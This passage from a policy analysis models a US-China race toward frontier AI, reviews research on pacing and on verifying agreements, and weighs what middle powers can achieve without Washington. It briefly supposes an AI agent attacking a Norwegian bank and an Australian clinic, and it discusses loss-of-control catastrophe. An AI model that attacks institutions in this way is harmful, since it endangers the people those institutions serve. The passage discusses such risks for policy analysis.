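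The Force's recommendations in February will be a good test of this. If Clayton asks Congress to require AI companies to report incidents, the administration will have accepted a limit that the companies can't decline, which would be a change of course.

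## Whether an agreement can work without the United States

The 20 countries behind the Finnish-Norwegian call have begun to seek international rules without the United States, but none of them has a leading frontier AI laboratory. Their success depends largely on whether they can change the decisions of the United States and China, the two countries that dominate frontier AI.

### A game for two frontier powers

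Suppose the United States and China each decide either to limit frontier AI development or to race. If both limit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing by either country also creates a probability p of a catastrophe that hurts both, which lowers each country's expected payoff by 10p. The numbers are illustrative.

| | China limits | China races |
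|---|---|---|
| US limits | US 3, China 3 | US 1 − 10p, China 4 − 10p |
| US races | US 4 − 10p, China 1 − 10p | US 2 − 10p, China 2 − 10p |

The United States and China face the same choice. If China limits, the United States gets 3 by limiting and 4 − 10p by racing, so racing is better only if p is below 0.1. If China races, the United States gets 1 − 10p by limiting and 2 − 10p by racing. It should then race whatever p is, because China has already created the danger and limiting would only put the United States behind.

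Below 10%, the countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both limited. Above 10%, each country prefers to limit if it trusts the other to do so, and to race if it does not.

The higher p is, the less the United States needs to trust China. If it thinks China will limit with probability q, it does better by limiting when q is greater than 1/(10p). It must be at least 67% confident in China if p is 15%, but only 50% confident if p is 20%. Verification can supply that confidence. Inspections that raised American confidence from 50% to 80% would lower the p above which limiting is worthwhile from 20% to 12.5%. If p is below 10%, even perfect inspections would not make a country limit unless the agreement also punished racing.

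Suppose that Beijing puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Washington puts it at 1%. Washington races, and Beijing expects this and races too, although by its own estimate it ends up with −1 when it could have had 3. One government's doubt about the risk is enough to make both race, and inspections wouldn't help, because Washington isn't racing out of distrust. Researchers' estimates fall on both sides of 10%, so two sincere governments could easily disagree in this way.

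In this game, even a government that doubts the danger has some reason to negotiate. If Washington puts the risk of disaster at 1%, it gets 1.9 if both sides race and 3 if both limit development, so it would gain from a limit that each side could enforce on the other. But this result depends on the assumption that a race is wasteful even when nothing goes wrong. Trump's officials probably think the opposite, since they expect fast development to make the country rich. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) are closer to their view. Two players who always develop unsafely would get 68 each if they escaped disaster, while two who always develop safely get 59 each. With those payoffs, safe development has the higher expected payoff only if the risk of disaster over the whole race exceeds about 13%.

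The small game leaves out a lot. The two countries decide once, at the same moment and from equal positions, so it can't reflect the experiment's main finding that players who fall behind develop less safely. They can't choose a partial limit, and there are no companies or elections. In the game, the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. The loss of 10 assigned to a catastrophe is also arbitrary. If it were 100, racing against a partner that limits would be the better choice only when the probability of catastrophe was below 1%, so people who agree on the probability can still disagree about racing.

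### What more detailed models add

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. The general pattern is the same as in the small game: the firms race when the risk is low, and both racing and pacing can be stable when it is intermediate. In one intermediate-risk example, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 per unit of initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better choice.

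Fudenberg and Koh's results differ from those of the small game when the risk is high. A leader then gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger depends on the most advanced system, so the leader's own restraint reduces it. They write about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, only the leading country can make everyone safer by itself, and an agreement that leaves it out is less likely to work.

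They also consider firms that can hide their newest models for a time. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Over part of the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is below a certain length. Rules that cover only released models would therefore miss the period when cheating is most tempting.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the preprint with the 15% chance of catastrophe, models two states instead of two firms. It compares the harm from losing control of superintelligence with the benefit of winning safely. For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, its formulas imply that each will pause if the other does once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times the benefit. Once the harm exceeds about 8.9 times the benefit, each will pause even if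 the other races. Between those values, whether they pause depends on trust, which is why *The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2025) calls the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The first of those values falls if losing the race harms a state less. It drops from 1.6 to about 0.8 when the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1. Promises to share medicines or technology with the loser could therefore make a pause easier to agree on, if the loser believed them.

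Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats the cost of losing control as an objective fact that both states know. They leave differing beliefs for later work, a serious gap when applying the model to a president who calls the danger a hoax.

### How governments could check an AI agreement

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed ways for countries to check one another's AI development under three example policies. They conclude that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. They are hopeful that governments with enough political will could make ambitious agreements work.

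*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is based on a literature review, whose findings 18 experts then checked for errors and omissions. The paper adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency, judges each verification method by its effectiveness, rate of false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and speed of setup, and groups the better methods into six layers. The rate of false alarms deserves more attention than it usually gets. In the small game, a false report that China is cheating lowers American trust as much as a true one, and could start a race that neither country wanted.

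Both studies are more useful to a coalition that includes the two frontier powers, the United States and China, because inspectors need permission to enter a data centre and most of the largest are in those two countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reflects this by proposing that the two powers lead the coalition, be the first members of its governing council and independently check each other's compliance. Other countries could develop inspection methods in the meantime, but they would have to practise on their own data centres.

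### What countries without frontier laboratories can do

Other countries can make racing less attractive. If they could impose a penalty k on any country that races, racing against a partner that limits would be worthwhile only if p were below (1 − k)/10. A penalty of 0.5 would halve the threshold to 5%. A penalty above 1 would make limiting the better choice even against a rival that races. Few of the measures available to these countries come close to that, though some would protect their own people regardless of what the frontier powers did.

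Market access is the most familiar of these measures. A government can require companies to meet safety conditions before they sell a model in its territory, as the AI Act does even for foreign companies. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members to use their combined markets this way, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They propose requiring independent audits and testing before release, and want a common agenda for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. A company would find it harder to leave all these markets than to leave one. But a sales condition doesn't stop a laboratory from using an unsold model to build the next one. Governments that rely on American models may also be reluctant to shut them out.

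Control over chip-making equipment affects development more directly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and East Asian companies supply other essential parts of the supply chain. If the Dutch and East Asian governments stopped exports, laboratories would eventually run short of new chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that allies use this leverage to win a proper part in an American-led AI project. If Washington refused, they could credibly threaten to build their own joint project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

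These countries have been moving closer to Washington. On 15 November, Japan, South Korea, Britain and six other partners signed an American-led declaration on securing AI supply chains, and officials expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to follow, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Even a new measure to curb China's access to chips, which Amodei supports, has met opposition in the Netherlands, The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, accepts that chip-making countries have real leverage but calls using it to halt AI "economically suicidal" (Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*). Laboratories could also keep using the chips they already own during an embargo.

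Governments can also share testing, which is much cheaper. Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership in October 2026, the text of which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They plan to develop compatible security standards, exchange sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. A small institute in Ottawa can then learn from UK AISI's experience without repeating its work. But sharing work doesn't help them test a model that neither institute can access, and the White House has already kept new models from UK AISI for several weeks.

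Incident reporting needs less American help because governments can require reports from victims, who are often within their own borders. Britain is considering a law requiring serious AI incidents to be reported, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). If an AI agent attacks a Norwegian bank and an Australian clinic in the same way, each attack may look like a minor fault until somebody compares the reports. But the victims may not know which company's agent attacked them, so that company's records would still matter.

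The remaining possibility is that companies adopt one country's standard everywhere, which is called the Brussels effect when the standard comes from the EU. It happened with the EU's privacy law because companies had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other markets. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe a disagreement over whether the same will happen with AI. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europeans full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions would be too expensive.

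Both sides may be right about different rules. A duty to publish documents can easily be limited to Europe. But if a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, the model will refuse them in Texas too, unless the refusals come from a filter that the company can switch off country by country.

Companies also adopt voluntary standards. On 4 December, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at a reception attended by executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under the principles, developers and deployers share responsibility for "foreseeable harms", but the principles are not intended to shape future regulation, The National reports. Burnham's Manchester compact would have the backing of governments, though the technical standards UK AISI is drafting for it are also voluntary.

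### The rules and coalitions that exist so far

Schwab and colleagues define "AI middle powers" as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but still influence how others use and regulate AI. They classified each provision in the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty of them, including the EU. They recorded whether each jurisdiction had rules on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents.

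Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the testing bodies had the power to act on what they found. The incident rules did not cover near misses and provided no way to combine related incidents that were each too small to report.

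The paper is a draft, and its data end on 30 July 2026, so it misses most of what governments did after the summer's break-ins. Still, the results suggest that many middle powers could do much more at home before asking for a treaty. A government that wants Washington to require testing would be more persuasive if its own law already required it.

The organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed a much tougher coalition, under a treaty that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, then move towards full economic isolation of any country that kept pursuing dangerous research. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. The idea is that each superpower would eventually prefer joining to being the last one outside.

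The population requirement alone is about 1.6 billion people. That would be very hard to reach without India, which signed the American-led supply-chain declaration in November. Leicht calls the proposal admirably honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but thinks countries could not be persuaded to accept it because every member would have a strong reason to defect. Washington could offer members better deals one at a time.

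One obstacle to a coalition is that no country wants to start alone. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that an AI policy adviser said at a private meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 that "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition first.

### What the landmine ban achieved without the great powers

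Supporters of partial agreements can point to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which governments signed in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not. Those that joined destroyed stockpiles, cleared land and mostly stopped producing mines. Clearing mines makes a country's own farmers safer even if the United States stays out of the treaty.

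The comparison with mines fails mainly because most countries have no frontier AI development to give up, so they can't remove the danger by changing their own behaviour. If every country except the United States and China banned frontier AI tomorrow, nearly all of the frontier laboratories would carry on as before. Mines are also cheap weapons that a rich army can largely do without, while the United States and China both expect AI to decide their economic and military standing.

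The treaty's recent history is discouraging too. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear Russia, which was never bound by it. Finland left even though its government evidently believes in international limits, as it is one of the two countries leading the call for control of frontier AI.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed 20 non-binding principles, but the United States and China declined (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at earlier summits. Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, though the new text was also more specific. An American refusal may therefore discourage other countries from signing an agreement.

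### Whether partial agreements only burden those who join

Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. In his view, a company that finds a foreign rule too annoying can ask the US government for help, and the country that made the rule then faces retaliation. Its own firms suffer, and the development of frontier AI does not change. He adds that such efforts weaken the case for AI safety in the United States, because opponents can call it a European import. He would rather these countries strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and prepare to lose jobs and tax revenue to American companies.

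Other advisers also doubt that these countries should confront Washington. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that democratic middle powers help the United States stay ahead of China and use America's need for their help as leverage. That might win them a share of the benefits, but it would speed up the race many of them say they fear.

Leicht thought it unrealistic to expect substantial enforcement of the EU's rules if they became a real burden to frontier developers. Since he wrote, the Commission has received its enforcement powers on schedule and reportedly plans formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than his argument suggested. But the Commission hasn't fined either company or taken a model off the market, and answering questions is a small expense for a rich laboratory.

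His objection is convincing against a limit on the pace of AI development if only middle powers accept it. If Mistral paused and OpenAI did not, Europe would fall behind and nobody would be noticeably safer. The objection is much weaker against shared testing and incident reporting, which cost little and help a country defend its hospitals even if no company in California changes anything. They also overlap with the defences he recommends.

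Another reply is that partial agreements lay the groundwork for when the frontier powers are more willing to cooperate. Researchers at Chatham House, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, expect meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Countries that had already agreed on what counts as a serious incident and how to investigate one could then offer the United States and China a definition and a procedure that were ready to use. This is a good reason to start early, though it assumes that the crisis would be severe enough to change minds but still leave time for a treaty.

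Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but that it will eventually need the United States and China to take part. Without them, a compact signed in Manchester could help its members detect and survive AI incidents, but it would hardly affect how fast companies build more capable systems.
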